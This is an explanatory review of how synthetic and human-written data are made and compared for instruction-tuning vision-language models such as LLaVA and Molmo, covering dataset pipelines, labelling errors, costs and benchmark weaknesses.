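# Synthetic and human-written data for instruction-tuning vision-language models: effects on accuracy and harmlessness

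## What is visual instruction tuning, and what counts as synthetic data?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can respond in text to images or video. Visual instruction tuning is the stage of training that teaches it to act as an assistant. Developers give it many examples, each with an image, an instruction and a good answer, and adjust its weights until it produces similar answers. People or other models can write the examples.

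*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with a model named LLaVA. Few suitable examples existed, partly because writing them by hand is slow and it was unclear what to ask crowd workers for, so the team had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, write 158,000 of them. Visual instruction tuning has therefore used synthetic data from the start. Synthetic data can be compared with data from people on accuracy, hallucination (statements in an answer that the image does not support) and harmlessness (not giving dangerous, hateful or offensive answers).

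### How a VLM works

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book, divides a VLM into an image encoder, a language model and a link between them. The encoder cuts a picture into patches, for instance squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch in its surroundings. The language model also works on vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and predicts each token from the ones before it. The link, or connector, converts the encoder's vectors into the kind that the language model takes as input. In LLaVA it was a single matrix $W$:

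$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output, and the vectors in $H_v$ have the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the picture as a sequence of extra tokens alongside the question.

The connector can be much smaller than the models it joins. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a connector of 50 million parameters to join an encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion, and trained only the connector. Most developers now train all the parts together at some stage. Qwen3.5, Alibaba's 2026 model family, was trained natively on mixed text, images and video, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), but it still has a separate vision encoder.

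### The stages of training

LLaVA's training had two stages. The first, caption pre-training, paired each of 595,000 images with a request for a brief description and used the original caption as the answer. This stage updated only the connector, while the encoder and the language model stayed frozen. The second stage, instruction tuning, used the 158,000 examples from GPT-4 and updated both the connector and the language model. Some developers add preference training, which steers a model towards the kinds of answers that people or another model judge to be better.

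Researchers still use this recipe for controlled comparisons that need little compute. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) compares image encoders by putting each into the LLaVA-1.5 setup, which uses 558,000 image-text pairs to train the connector and then 665,000 examples for instruction tuning.

In large production models, instruction tuning follows a much larger amount of pre-training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training only the connector on 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens, followed by instruction tuning on about 1.2 million samples. Distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) and reinforcement learning come last. The pre-training data already contains questions and answers about images, so the model begins learning to answer questions before instruction tuning. *VIVAS* (2026)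 follows a similar order, ending with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to match human preferences. Results from LLaVA-style experiments may therefore only partly apply to these models.

### What the model copies from its data

During instruction tuning the model assigns a probability to every token of the answer in the training example, given the image, the instruction and the answer so far. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of that answer:

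$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v,\, X_{\text{instruct}},\, x_{<i}\right)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $X_{\text{instruct}}$ is the instruction, $x_1$ to $x_L$ are the tokens of the answer, $x_{<i}$ are the answer tokens before the $i$-th, and $\theta$ denotes the weights that the developers train. The image and instruction are only context, so the model is not trained to predict them.

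One of LLaVA's examples uses a photo of people packing luggage into a car in an underground garage. The question is what type of vehicle the image features, and the answer begins "The image features a black sport utility vehicle". After "a black", the next token is "sport". If the model gives "sport" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Giving probability to "van" does not reduce the loss, although one of the five human captions for the photo calls the vehicle a van.

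So the model learns the fact, but also learns to answer in a full sentence with the same stock opening and amount of detail. If the dataset had contained only the label "SUV", training with the same loss would have taught it to reply in one word. The loss also doesn't compare the answer with the picture. GPT-4 wrote a longer description of this photo too, with one person near the left of the car, another in the middle and a third on the right. It worked from captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects, without seeing the photo. If the boxes had missed a fourth person, training would have pushed the model towards the wrong count.

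Lee and colleagues' model copied the format of its training data. Their 131,072 training conversations had an empty block before each answer, where the language model would normally write its reasoning. After training, the model stopped reasoning before it answered. The language model's weights had not changed, so this behavior came from the small connector alone, and the team needed a round of reinforcement learning to undo it.

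### From human-written to synthetic

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*, define synthetic data as artificial data that comes from algorithms, generative models or simulations rather than directly from people. In instruction tuning, the term covers examples in which a model or program wrote the instructions or answers. Human and machine work can be combined to varying degrees, so it helps to ask where the knowledge of the image came from and who chose the words.

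| Kind of data | Source of the knowledge about the image | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people write or speak | People | People |
| Human labels from older datasets, plus an instruction | People | People, often in one word |
| Model drafts that people correct | People, often with a captioning model | A model, then people |
| Text from human captions | People, through their captions | A language model |
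| Text from a teacher model with access to the image | The teacher model | The teacher model |
| A model's own outputs | The model itself | The model itself |

Real datasets seldom fit into a single category. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) closely document the data for a family of open VLMs of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI. They class five of their new datasets as human, but a language model wrote part of the text in four of them. For the video captions, annotators described clips aloud, as they had for the institute's earlier PixMo image data. A speech recogniser transcribed the descriptions, a language model rewrote the transcripts, and another step merged in details from captions by an earlier Molmo model. The resulting captions average 924 words per video.

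The same project's question-answering set has 140,000 pairs, and people wrote the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then drafted each answer from a machine-made caption, and the annotator either accepted the draft or improved it in dialogue with the model. Where annotators accepted a draft, Molmo2 was trained on a proprietary model's wording. Clark and colleagues stress that they did not distil from proprietary models, and Claude did work from the caption rather than the video.

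Human labels with an added instruction come from research datasets that predate visual instruction tuning, such as collections of questions about photos with very short answers. Developers rephrase these datasets as instructions and combine them. *SVIT* (2023) mentions one such collection of 26 public datasets, which also included LLaVA's machine-written examples. *SVIT*'s own 4.2 million examples belong with the text generated from human captions, because GPT-4 wrote them using captions, region descriptions and object boxes made by people.

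A teacher model that can see the image doesn't have to rely on captions. *To See is to Believe* (2023) argues for using such a teacher because recast labels and text-only teachers both limit how fine-grained a VLM's understanding can become. Its examples came from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. By 2026 this was ordinary practice, and Lee and colleagues used conversations generated by Kimi-K3, which received each image directly. The drawback is that the teacher's own mistakes about the image now enter the data, with no human caption as a basis for what it writes.

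In the extreme case, a model trains on its own output. In one phase of Qwen3-VL's distillation, a smaller model generates answers, and training moves its token probabilities closer to those a stronger teacher model assigns to the same text.

The word "synthetic" can also apply to different parts of one example. The image may be synthetic. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes program-drawn geometry diagrams with two million question-answer pairs. The program that draws a diagram can also supply the correct answer, whereas a captioner can't guarantee a correct answer about a photo. The question may be synthetic while the answer is human. For Molmo2's pointing data, a language model wrote over 650,000 queries about videos, and people clicked on the right spot in the right frame. For Molmo2's question-answering set, people wrote the questions and a model drafted the answers. The judgement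 may also be synthetic, as when the Qwen team used models to score candidate answers and dropped the poor ones before training. A claim that synthetic data helps or harms a VLM is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these parts a machine supplied.

### The measures, and what they leave out

Most comparisons of training data rely on a few tests. One is *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tests broad ability with yes/no questions in 14 subtasks, ten for perception and four for cognition. Each image has two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200 for a subtask, 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition. Random guessing yields 75 per subtask, or 750 for perception.

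Four of MME's subtasks have only 20 images each, so a single wrong answer can lower the score by 7.5 points. Refusals also count as errors. GPT-4V declined to identify people, so it scored zero on the celebrity subtask and ranked tenth in perception. With the best model's 179 points on that subtask, it would have ranked second. A change in MME score can therefore reflect a change in how often a model refuses to answer rather than in how well it perceives images.

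*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) also measures broad ability, and its 2024 version has 3,217 multiple-choice questions on 20 skills. A model must answer each question several times, with the choices in rotated order, and gets credit only if it is right every time, so it can't gain by favouring the letter A. When a reply contains no clear letter, GPT-4 matches it to one of the choices, and it agreed with human matching in 91.5% of cases. This step greatly affects the scores of models that follow instructions badly, and it raised VisualGLM-6B's score by 23 points. MMBench does not measure how well a model answers without a list of choices.

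Scores on broad tests may also reflect knowledge unrelated to the picture. Lee and colleagues tested their largest model on MMMU, a multiple-choice test with images across many academic subjects, but withheld the images. It answered 63.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.4% when it had the images. MMBench is partly protected against this because its makers used text-only models to find questions that need no image and removed the unsuitable ones.

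LLaVA-Bench, from the original LLaVA paper, measures the quality of free-form answers. One version has 90 questions on 30 photos, and a harder one has 60 questions on 24 varied images. A text-only GPT-4 writes a reference answer from a detailed description of the image. GPT-4 then grades the reference and the VLM's answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and the VLM's result is its score as a percentage of the reference's score. On the 90-question version, LLaVA scored 85.1% with instruction tuning and 21.5% without it.

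The judge never receives the image, so it cannot directly confirm a true detail that the description omits or catch a false one that sounds plausible. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training answers and the reference answers, and also graded the results, so a high score may partly reflect similarity to GPT-4. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, warn of such model-specific bias wherever language models do the scoring. The test is also noisy. On the harder version, LLaVA scored 52.5 on detailed descriptions, with a standard deviation of 6.3 over three runs.

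POPE measures object hallucination, in which a model describes objects that aren't in the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* because counting invented objects in captions gave unstable results. The share of LLaVA's captions with at least one invented object was 32.7% when the prompt requested a "short caption" and 62.7% when it requested a "brief description". POPE's questions are only about whether a given object is in the image, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. The absent objects are chosen at random, from common objects, or from objects that often appear with those in the image. The last group is the hardest to reject because its objects are likely to be in such an image.

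An early LLaVA answered yes to about 95% of POPE's questions about random objects and got 54.4% right, barely above chance. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still 68.7. A model that always answers yes scores 66.7, so an F1 score in the high sixties is little better than that, yet several papers report F1 alone. POPE does not test colours, numbers or positions, or measure what a model invents in a long description. Its usual answer key is based on labels from COCO, a widely used set of annotated photos. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected errors in those labels, and the ranking of models shifted notably.

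The basic measure of harmlessness is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Papers often call it the attack success rate, and Zhang and colleagues list it as ASR among the safety measures for vision-language data. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose and on who decides whether a half-hearted reply counts as an answer. A model that declines everything scores zero, so the rate is of little use without a matching figure for over-refusal, which is when a model declines harmless requests that look harmful. The rate also doesn't count offensive replies to innocent questions, such as an insult in the caption of an ordinary family photo.

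## How is each kind of data made, and what does each get wrong?

The 158,000 examples that GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA are called LLaVA-Instruct. Later datasets use broadly the same method but change which model or person examines the image or checks the text. Each change removes some errors and introduces others.

### A teacher that cannot see the picture

Liu and colleagues started from COCO photos. For each photo, they gave GPT-4 only text, consisting of five captions written by people and a list of labelled boxes around objects. They told GPT-4 that it was a visual assistant looking at a single image and should answer as if it could see that image. They asked for questions about the types, number, actions and positions of objects, and only for questions with definite answers. They also asked for more complex questions, with detailed answers that included examples or reasoning steps "to make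 the content more convincing". The prompt ended with a few examples written by people and the text for the new photo, and GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers in the same form.

This produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 long descriptions and 77,000 reasoning examples, such as a question about the challenges facing the people in a photo. The team also tried generating examples with ChatGPT, but GPT-4's were consistently better, for instance in spatial reasoning. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) attributes this partly to ChatGPT's poor handling of box coordinates.

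People wrote only a handful of seed examples specially for the dataset, and these didn't stick strictly to the captions. One uses five captions of a snowy street, including "A red fire hydrant is deep in the snow." The seed conversation asks whether the snow covers the hydrant fully or partly, and answers that a significant portion is covered but the hydrant is still partly visible. That is a reasonable guess, but there isn't enough information in the captions to confirm it. In another example, the answer to a question about the type of skiing opens with "Based on what I can see in the photo" and then guesses cross-country. GPT-4 therefore had examples to imitate in which the writer fills gaps with likely details and writes as if looking at the image.

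The photo of people loading an SUV in a garage shows what can go wrong. Its input had twelve boxes, each given as the positions of its four edges. Six of them matter here. The table gives left and right edges as percentages of the photo's width, measured from the left, and top and bottom edges as percentages of its height, measured from the top:

| Label | Left | Right | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
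| Car (the SUV) | 26.1 | 78.7 | 10.1 | 62.6 |
| Car | 78.6 | 84.8 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Car | 78.3 | 82.7 | 27.0 | 33.5 |
| Car | 86.0 | 89.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 |
| Backpack | 75.5 | 84.6 | 41.3 | 69.2 |
| Suitcase | 75.8 | 84.5 | 41.3 | 69.0 |

The suitcase's box lies inside the backpack's box and fills 95% of it. People almost certainly labelled one bag twice, as a backpack and as a suitcase. GPT-4 wrote its description without seeing the picture, so it included that bag twice, for a total of two backpacks and two suitcases.

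The description also puts one of the other cars behind the SUV "and slightly to the left", but all three of those cars have boxes at or beyond the SUV's right-hand edge, and no car has a box on the left. This error came from GPT-4, not from the human labels. A model trained on this description learns from both errors.

### Teachers that receive the image

*To See is to Believe* shows several such errors from LLaVA-Instruct, mostly wrong colours and locations, as the reason for building a new dataset, LVIS-Instruct4V. Its images come from LVIS, which relabels COCO photos with a much larger vocabulary of objects. GPT-4V received 110,000 of these images with their bounding boxes. For each image, it wrote a conversation, asking and answering its own questions, and a description guided by the boxes, for 220,000 examples in total.

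Two conversations about the same photo of a child at a table show the difference. The one in LLaVA-Instruct has questions about whether the child is a boy or a girl and what she is doing, which is about as much as a caption would support. GPT-4V's conversation mentions a wineglass, wine bottles, a vase of flowers and a stove in the background, and places the glass and the flowers to the child's left.

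To show that this holds in general, the team counted words for position, number, size, colour, material and shape, and found more of them per instruction than in LLaVA-Instruct. This count measures how detailed the text is, not whether it is true, and each added detail could also be wrong. The training results were mixed too. When the team replaced LLaVA-Instruct with the new conversations in the training data of LLaVA-1.5, the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the harder version of LLaVA-Bench, where a judge rates the answers, rose from 70.7 to 76.7. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are present, slipped from 85.9 to 85.3, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 85.9 to 84.0.

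Teacher models that can see the image have also struggled to give exact locations. *GENIXER* (Zhao, Zhou and Shou, 2023) shows two cases in which GPT-4V failed to give the correct bounding box when writing a training example about locating an object. Two hand-picked cases do not give an error rate, and GPT-4V is an old model. But the weakness lasted, at least for video. Clark and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, a much later Google model, still missed most of the time when pointing at things in a video.

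ShareGPT4V, also from 2023, used GPT-4V to write long captions instead of conversations. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) use it as their example of a wider practice in which developers release open VLMs trained on text from closed ones, so that the open models are in effect distillations of the closed ones. In *PerceptionLM*, Cho, Madotto and colleagues (2025) are also concerned about measurement, because outsiders don't know what a proprietary teacher was trained on. If it was trained on the questions in a public benchmark, or on private data resembling them, its student may score well for that reason.

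### Pipelines of open models

Cho and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore built a set of 66.1 million synthetic examples using only open models. Nearly half are about charts and documents, and the rest about ordinary photos and videos. For a photo, Meta's Llama 3 writes short and long captions. A text-only language model then writes questions and answers from the captions, any text that software has recognised in the image, and other available information about the image.

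Video data takes more steps to make. A scene detector cuts the video into clips of about 30 seconds, and the pipeline picks out key frames. Llama 3 captions the frames, while an early version of the team's own VLM captions the whole clip. A language model combines these captions with the video's existing labels, if any, such as action names and times, into one detailed caption. A language model then writes questions and answers from that caption.

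Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be noisy. Errors can get through because only the captioning models receive the image. If one of them mislabels a spatula as a knife, the merging step has little information to correct the error, and the last step may produce a question that assumes the knife is there. The model that writes the questions works only from text, as GPT-4 did for LLaVA-Instruct, but its captions are machine-generated, while GPT-4's were written by people.

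GENIXER avoids this relay by training one VLM to write the data. VLMs ordinarily learn to answer a given question about an image. Zhao, Zhou and Shou instead trained LLaVA-1.5 to produce both the question and the answer from an image and a general request, such as one for a clear question-answer pair. They then ran it on 1.4 million unlabeled images. Another open model, Fuyu-8B, checked whether each question-answer pair was true of its image. The pipeline kept a pair only if Fuyu answered yes with a probability above 0.7, which left 915,000 pairs.

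The Fuyu filter discarded about 35% of the output, which suggests that raw output from an open model of that period needed heavy pruning. That figure isn't an error rate, because Fuyu will have rejected some good pairs and accepted mistakes that it would have made itself. The generator learned to write dialogues partly from a questionable source, LLaVA-Instruct's 58,000 conversations, whose writer had no access to the images.

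### What people contribute to "human" data

In *Vision-Flan*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) reused labels that people had given for older research datasets, rather than asking anyone to describe pictures, and concentrated the human effort on the instructions. They hired seven annotators, all computer science graduate students, from 21 candidates after two rounds of training and testing. Two senior PhD students acted as expert researchers.

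The experts searched for good datasets, and the annotators converted each item into an image, an instruction, sometimes an extra text input, and an answer. They also derived new tasks from existing labels. Some combine two labels, such as giving both a caption and the background knowledge attached to an image. Others simplify the original task, such as using COCO's object boxes to ask which object from a list is in the photo. For each new task, the team solved 20 items by hand and accepted the task if their answers matched the labels. An annotator then wrote an instruction, and an expert sent it back for revision until a person could follow it easily. The team took up to 10,000 items per task, for a total of 1.66 million examples across 187 tasks.

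One instruction therefore covers almost 9,000 examples on average. The answers are the old labels, sometimes set into a fixed sentence, and most are very short. For example, the full answer to a request for an aircraft's maker is "British Aerospace". The labels also contain mistakes by the people who made them. In one of the paper's sample tasks, the model has to read out all the text in a photo of a seafood sign, and the reference answer includes "FREH FISH DAILY".

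PixMo, the image data behind the Allen Institute for AI's first Molmo models, contains far more new human work. Deitke and colleagues wanted long, detailed captions, but found that people typing them took a long time and mentioned only a few prominent things. Typists could also paste in text from a commercial VLM. Annotators therefore described the images aloud, and the recordings served as proof that a person had made the description. At first three people described each image for at least 60 seconds, and later one person did so for at least 90. They had seven questions to cover, including what objects there are and how many, what any text says, and which subtle details are noticeable.

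Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings. A language model then removed the traces of speech and evened out the style, or merged several people's transcripts into one caption. The captions cover 712,000 images and average 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO's. Much of their phrasing comes from a model, although people supplied the facts. Molmo trained on both the raw transcripts and the cleaned captions, so its training data included some of the speakers' own wording.

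A larger share of PixMo's question set is machine-made. An annotator picked an image and wrote a question. Text-recognition software and a captioning model trained on PixMo's captions processed the image, and a language model wrote an answer from their output without seeing the image. The annotator either accepted the answer or explained what was wrong and asked for a revision, repeating this until the answer was satisfactory. The set has 162,000 question-answer pairs.

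One annotator asked what kind of car was in a picture. The answer names an Audi R8, then adds that it is known for its sleek design, has a mid-mounted engine, and is popular with enthusiasts. Such unrequested detail is typical of the language model that drafted the answer. Accepting a draft is also easier than writing an answer, but the annotator has to notice what is wrong in a fluent paragraph, where omissions are easy to miss.

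Deitke and colleagues defend the use of closed language models here. They argue that open models will eventually be good enough to replace closed ones, whereas using one VLM to build another is circular. This argument is about openness, not the accuracy of the text.

Clark and colleagues extended these methods to video for Molmo2. Software split each video into clips of 10 to 30 seconds, with shorter clips where more was happening. Workers watched each clip with the sound off, described it aloud, corrected the automatic transcript, and then described the whole video. This produced captions for 431,000 clips and 104,000 full videos. For the question set, the researchers discouraged questions that were vague, subjective or about facts that could not be verified from the video, such as a person's name. They also excluded counting questions, because Molmo2 answers those by pointing. A language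 model then removed pairs whose question and answer did not match.

Cho and colleagues also made video data that they call human-annotated, though they use the term broadly. The larger part of it is a set of 2.4 million questions about fine details of human activity. Models wrote the questions and drafted the answers, then people watched the clips and confirmed or replaced each answer.

| Dataset described as human | Who wrote the question or instruction | Who wrote the answer |
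|---|---|---|
| Vision-Flan | People, once per task | People, as labels for older datasets |
| PixMo captions | People, as standard prompts | People aloud, then a language model |
| PixMo questions | People | A language model, until a person accepted it |
| PixMo points | People | People, by clicking |
| Molmo2 questions | People | A language model, with people's corrections |
| PerceptionLM's activity questions | A model | A model, or a person if the draft was wrong |

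In these sets, the model trains on only three kinds of answer that no language model wrote or edited: Vision-Flan's old labels, the clicks in PixMo's pointing data, and the raw transcripts behind PixMo's captions. Most of the rest is better understood as machine-written text for which people supplied facts or corrections. Experiments that compare "human" with "synthetic" data therefore often compare two amounts of human involvement.

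### Measured errors

Few teams have checked a sample of their instruction data and published the result. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) did so for a small synthetic set in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*. GPT-4V captioned 5,000 COCO photos. GPT-4 then used a caption and a formatting instruction, such as to write only in lowercase, to write a question and an answer that should follow the instruction. The team inspected 100 random items by hand. The question and answer agreed with the image in 95 items, and the answer followed the formatting instruction in 83. More than 80 items met both criteria.

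One of the failures is a question that wrongly assumes the photo shows two horses pulling a carriage. In another, the answer about a chef and a wood-fired oven is true but ignores an instruction to repeat a certain word. Errors of this second kind were over three times as common as the first. They add nothing false to the data, but they train the model to ignore part of a request.

These figures are rough because they come from only 100 items. The 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 98% for the share that agrees with the image, and about 74% to 90% for the share that follows the format. The items are also short, and a long description makes many more claims that could be false. Both teachers date from 2023, so current ones would probably do better.

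Comparable audits of human-written instruction data are hard to find. Shiono and colleagues cite earlier findings that ChatGPT-family models match and sometimes beat crowd workers at labelling text, but that task doesn't involve looking at images.

The closest figure comes from Molmo2's tracking data. Annotators watched a video with some objects marked and wrote a phrase that fitted only a chosen few of them, such as certain dancers in a troupe. Other workers then checked the phrases in a separate round, and about 70% passed. Comparing this with the 95% doesn't show that people make more mistakes than GPT-4, because the task is much harder (a phrase fails if it fits even one extra dancer) and the published figure doesn't separate false phrases from ambiguous ones. It does show that a first human draft can need a lot of correction. For their counting and pointing tests, Clark and colleagues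 used items where two annotators had independently given the same answer.

Vision-Flan checked 20 items per new task, which is too few to reliably catch labeling errors. If a tenth of a task's labels were wrong, 20 randomly chosen items would still all be right about 12% of the time. The check also covered only the new tasks, so any errors in the older datasets carried over. COCO's labels contain some, as the corrections to POPE's answer key showed. In the task that asks which object is in the photo, an object that COCO's annotators overlooked could be listed as a wrong option.

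### Costs

Prices per example are published even less often than error rates, but the published procedures allow an estimate of the time. PixMo's captions are based on 1.3 million recordings of at least 60 seconds each, or over 21,000 hours of speech. Recording that much would take one person more than ten years of full-time work, not counting the time to look at the images or check anything, and few academic groups could pay for it.

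Vision-Flan was far cheaper per example because it reused labels that other people had already paid for. Nine people turned these labels into 1.66 million examples. The drawback is that the needs of earlier researchers determined its tasks and the style of its answers.

Zhao and colleagues say they trained their own generator partly because GPT-4V is expensive to use at scale. The training took about 14 hours. Once such a model exists, making another million examples takes only computing time. People have to spend time on every example, so the last of PixMo's recordings took as long to make as the first. This is why the newer projects have people talk, click or correct a draft, and leave most of the typing to a model.

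## Does machine-generated data add ability or only change how answers read?

Xu and colleagues compared human-labelled and synthetic data within one model architecture and concluded that GPT-4's examples changed the format of a model's answers to one people prefer but added little ability. Their experiments support this fairly well for LLaVA-Instruct, which GPT-4 wrote without access to the images. Other results are evidence against extending the claim to synthetic data in general.

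### Vision-Flan's main comparison

Xu and colleagues used LLaVA's architecture with Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter language model, starting from a version that had been pre-trained on captions but not instruction-tuned. They trained it for one pass over Vision-Flan's 1.66 million human-labelled examples to produce Vision-Flan Base. They then trained Base for another 128 steps on 1,000 random examples from LLaVA-Instruct to produce Vision-Flan Chat. The original LLaVA, which was instruction-tuned only on examples generated by GPT-4, served as the purely synthetic case.

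| Instruction tuning | MMBench | MME | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 936.3 | 32.4 | not given |
| Synthetic only (LLaVA) | 38.7 | 1151.6 | 70.8 | 33.4 |
| Human-labelled only (Base) | 69.8 | 1537.8 | 38.5 | 33.4 |
| Human-labelled, then 1,000 synthetic (Chat) | 67.6 | 1490.6 | 78.3 | 38.0 |

MMBench and MME questions have fixed answers, while LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet questions ask for free-form ones. Each MM-Vet question combines several skills, and GPT-4 grades the answer for correctness against a reference, not for helpfulness or detail.

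Vision-Flan Base did far better than LLaVA on MMBench and MME but far worse on LLaVA-Bench, where the judge gave lower scores to the short answers it had learned from Vision-Flan. Further training on 1,000 synthetic examples, equal to 0.06% of Base's training data, doubled its LLaVA-Bench score but lowered its MMBench score by 2 points and its MME score by 47.

LLaVA's MMBench score in this table is doubtful. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, lists 38.7 for an older LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter language model, but Xu and colleagues give the same number for a model with 13 billion parameters. If they took it from the smaller model, the 31-point gap between LLaVA and Base partly reflects model size. That would also explain why synthetic data seems to have made the untuned model worse.

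The MME scores are more reliable evidence. Synthetic data raised the untuned model's score by 215 points, over a third of the 601-point gain from human-labelled data. Xu and colleagues found that 100 synthetic examples were enough to raise the score and that adding more did not raise it further. A hundred examples can hardly teach a model to recognise new things, so the gain probably came from learning how to respond to the question.

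### What the LLaVA-Bench gain consisted of

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how little LLaVA-Bench depends on the picture. They replaced Base's language model with LLaMA 2 Chat, a Meta chat model of the same architecture that had never trained on images. Base's MMBench score fell from 69.8 to 47.2 and its MME score from 1537.8 to 852.6, but its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 38.5 to 69.9, almost level with LLaVA's. The same swap in the model without any instruction tuning raised its LLaVA-Bench score from 32.4 to 59.2.

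A language model that can barely interpret the encoder's output can therefore score well on LLaVA-Bench by writing long, fluent answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the test relies on the language model's priors about such scenes, and that training on GPT-4's examples produces the long answers that GPT-4 rates highly as a judge. This supports their interpretation of the 1,000 examples and means that LLaVA-Bench cannot show whether synthetic data adds ability.

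The gain on MM-Vet is harder to dismiss as a change in style, because MM-Vet grades correctness. LLaVA and Base tied at 33.4, and Chat reached 38.0. The synthetic examples probably didn't teach Base new facts about images in 128 steps. More likely, longer answers let the model state things it could already recognise but had left out. For a user the effect is much the same, since a vague one-word answer isn't much help even when the model could have given a better one.

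The human-labelled data also improved long answers. When Xu and colleagues trained Vision-Flan Chat without Vision-Flan's generation tasks, such as captioning, its LLaVA-Bench score dropped from 78.3 to 68.1.

Increasing the number of synthetic examples beyond 1,000 lowered Base's LLaVA-Bench score and did not improve its MME score at any amount up to 158,000. LLaVA-Instruct has only three types of example, all phrased similarly, so a model can learn the style quickly. After that, it has mainly the content left to learn, some of which GPT-4 guessed. More synthetic examples also made the model more likely to answer yes, even about objects that weren't in the image.

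### One stage or two

Developers commonly mix human-labelled and synthetic examples in a single stage. Xu and colleagues compared this with their two-stage method:

| Method | Synthetic examples | MME | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed with Vision-Flan | 1,000 | 1364.0 | 52.7 | 36.6 |
| Mixed with Vision-Flan | 158,000 | 1317.9 | 63.9 | 36.8 |
| Two stages | 1,000 | 1490.6 | 78.3 | 38.0 |

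The reason two stages worked better is untested, but the proportions suggest one. With 1,000 synthetic examples in the mixture, there are about 1,660 human-labelled answers for every synthetic one, so almost every update trains the model towards brevity. Even all 158,000 synthetic examples make up only 9% of the mixture. In the two-stage method, the last 128 steps all train the model towards long answers, and this stage is short enough to leave most earlier learning intact.

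The mixture also gives conflicting signals about answer length. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ALLaVA* that Vision-Flan's short answers often come without a format prompt, an instruction about the form of the answer. Without one, a model trained on both one-word and paragraph-long answers to similar questions has no clear indication of which kind to give.

These explanations don't account for everything in the table. Mixing in 1,000 synthetic examples left the MME score 174 points below Base's 1537.8, while training on 1,000 of them at the end left it only 47 points below. Such a small part of the mixture should not have such a large effect. Some of the drop may come from variation between training runs, and Xu and colleagues report only one score for each setting.

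LLaVA-1.5 dealt with the problem in a single stage. It responded to models such as InstructBLIP, which had trained on a mixture of short and long answers. When asked whether a picture was unusual and told to explain in detail, InstructBLIP replied "yes". Liu and colleagues blamed ambiguous prompts and a frozen language model, so they trained the language model and, for short-answer questions, added an instruction to use "a single word or phrase".

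A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 809.6 on MME. Adding VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photos with short human answers, raised the score to 1197.0, and then adding the format prompt raised it to 1323.8. The prompt added 127 points without containing information about any image, so a sizeable change in MME can come from format alone.

LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 training examples include LLaVA-Instruct's 158,000 examples and 40,000 text conversations between users and ChatGPT. The remaining 70% or so are human labels in various forms. With 13 billion parameters, the model scored 1531.3 on MME, 67.7 on MMBench and 72.5 on LLaVA-Bench. It beat both of Xu and colleagues' mixtures on MME and LLaVA-Bench. Vision-Flan Chat still scored higher on LLaVA-Bench, but two training stages are evidently not necessary if the instructions specify the form of the answer.

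To isolate the effect of format instructions, Shiono and colleagues trained models on either 5,000 synthetic examples with such instructions or a closely matched synthetic set without them. They then gave the models text classification tasks with arbitrary labels, such as replying "foo" if a film review is positive. Models trained with format instructions generally followed these requests more accurately. But training on LLaVA-Instruct, a synthetic dataset with no explicit format instructions, markedly reduced the language model's ability to follow them.

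Their scoring also shows how easily format affects a score that seems to measure accuracy. The scoring compares the words in the reply with those in the correct label. If the label is "positive" and the model replies "the movie review is positive", the reply gets 0.4 out of 1, although the model judged the review correctly.

### Source, size and number of tasks

Vision-Flan and LLaVA-Instruct differ in much more than who wrote the answers. Vision-Flan is also over ten times as large, covers far more tasks, has shorter answers and comes from people who saw the images. The main comparison changes all of these at once, but a further experiment by Xu and colleagues separates size from variety within the human-labelled data:

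| Total examples | Tasks | Examples per task | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 58.3 | 723.9 |
| 100,000 | 187 | 500 | 58.8 | 1314.3 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 58.8 | 897.3 |
| 200,000 | 187 | 1,000 | 63.5 | 1373.5 |

Dataset size cannot explain Vision-Flan's lead on MME. Training on 100,000 Vision-Flan examples across all its tasks gave a score of 1314.3, compared with 1151.6 for LLaVA's 158,000 examples. Halving the data also made little difference to LLaVA-1.5, which kept over 98% of its performance when trained on a random half.

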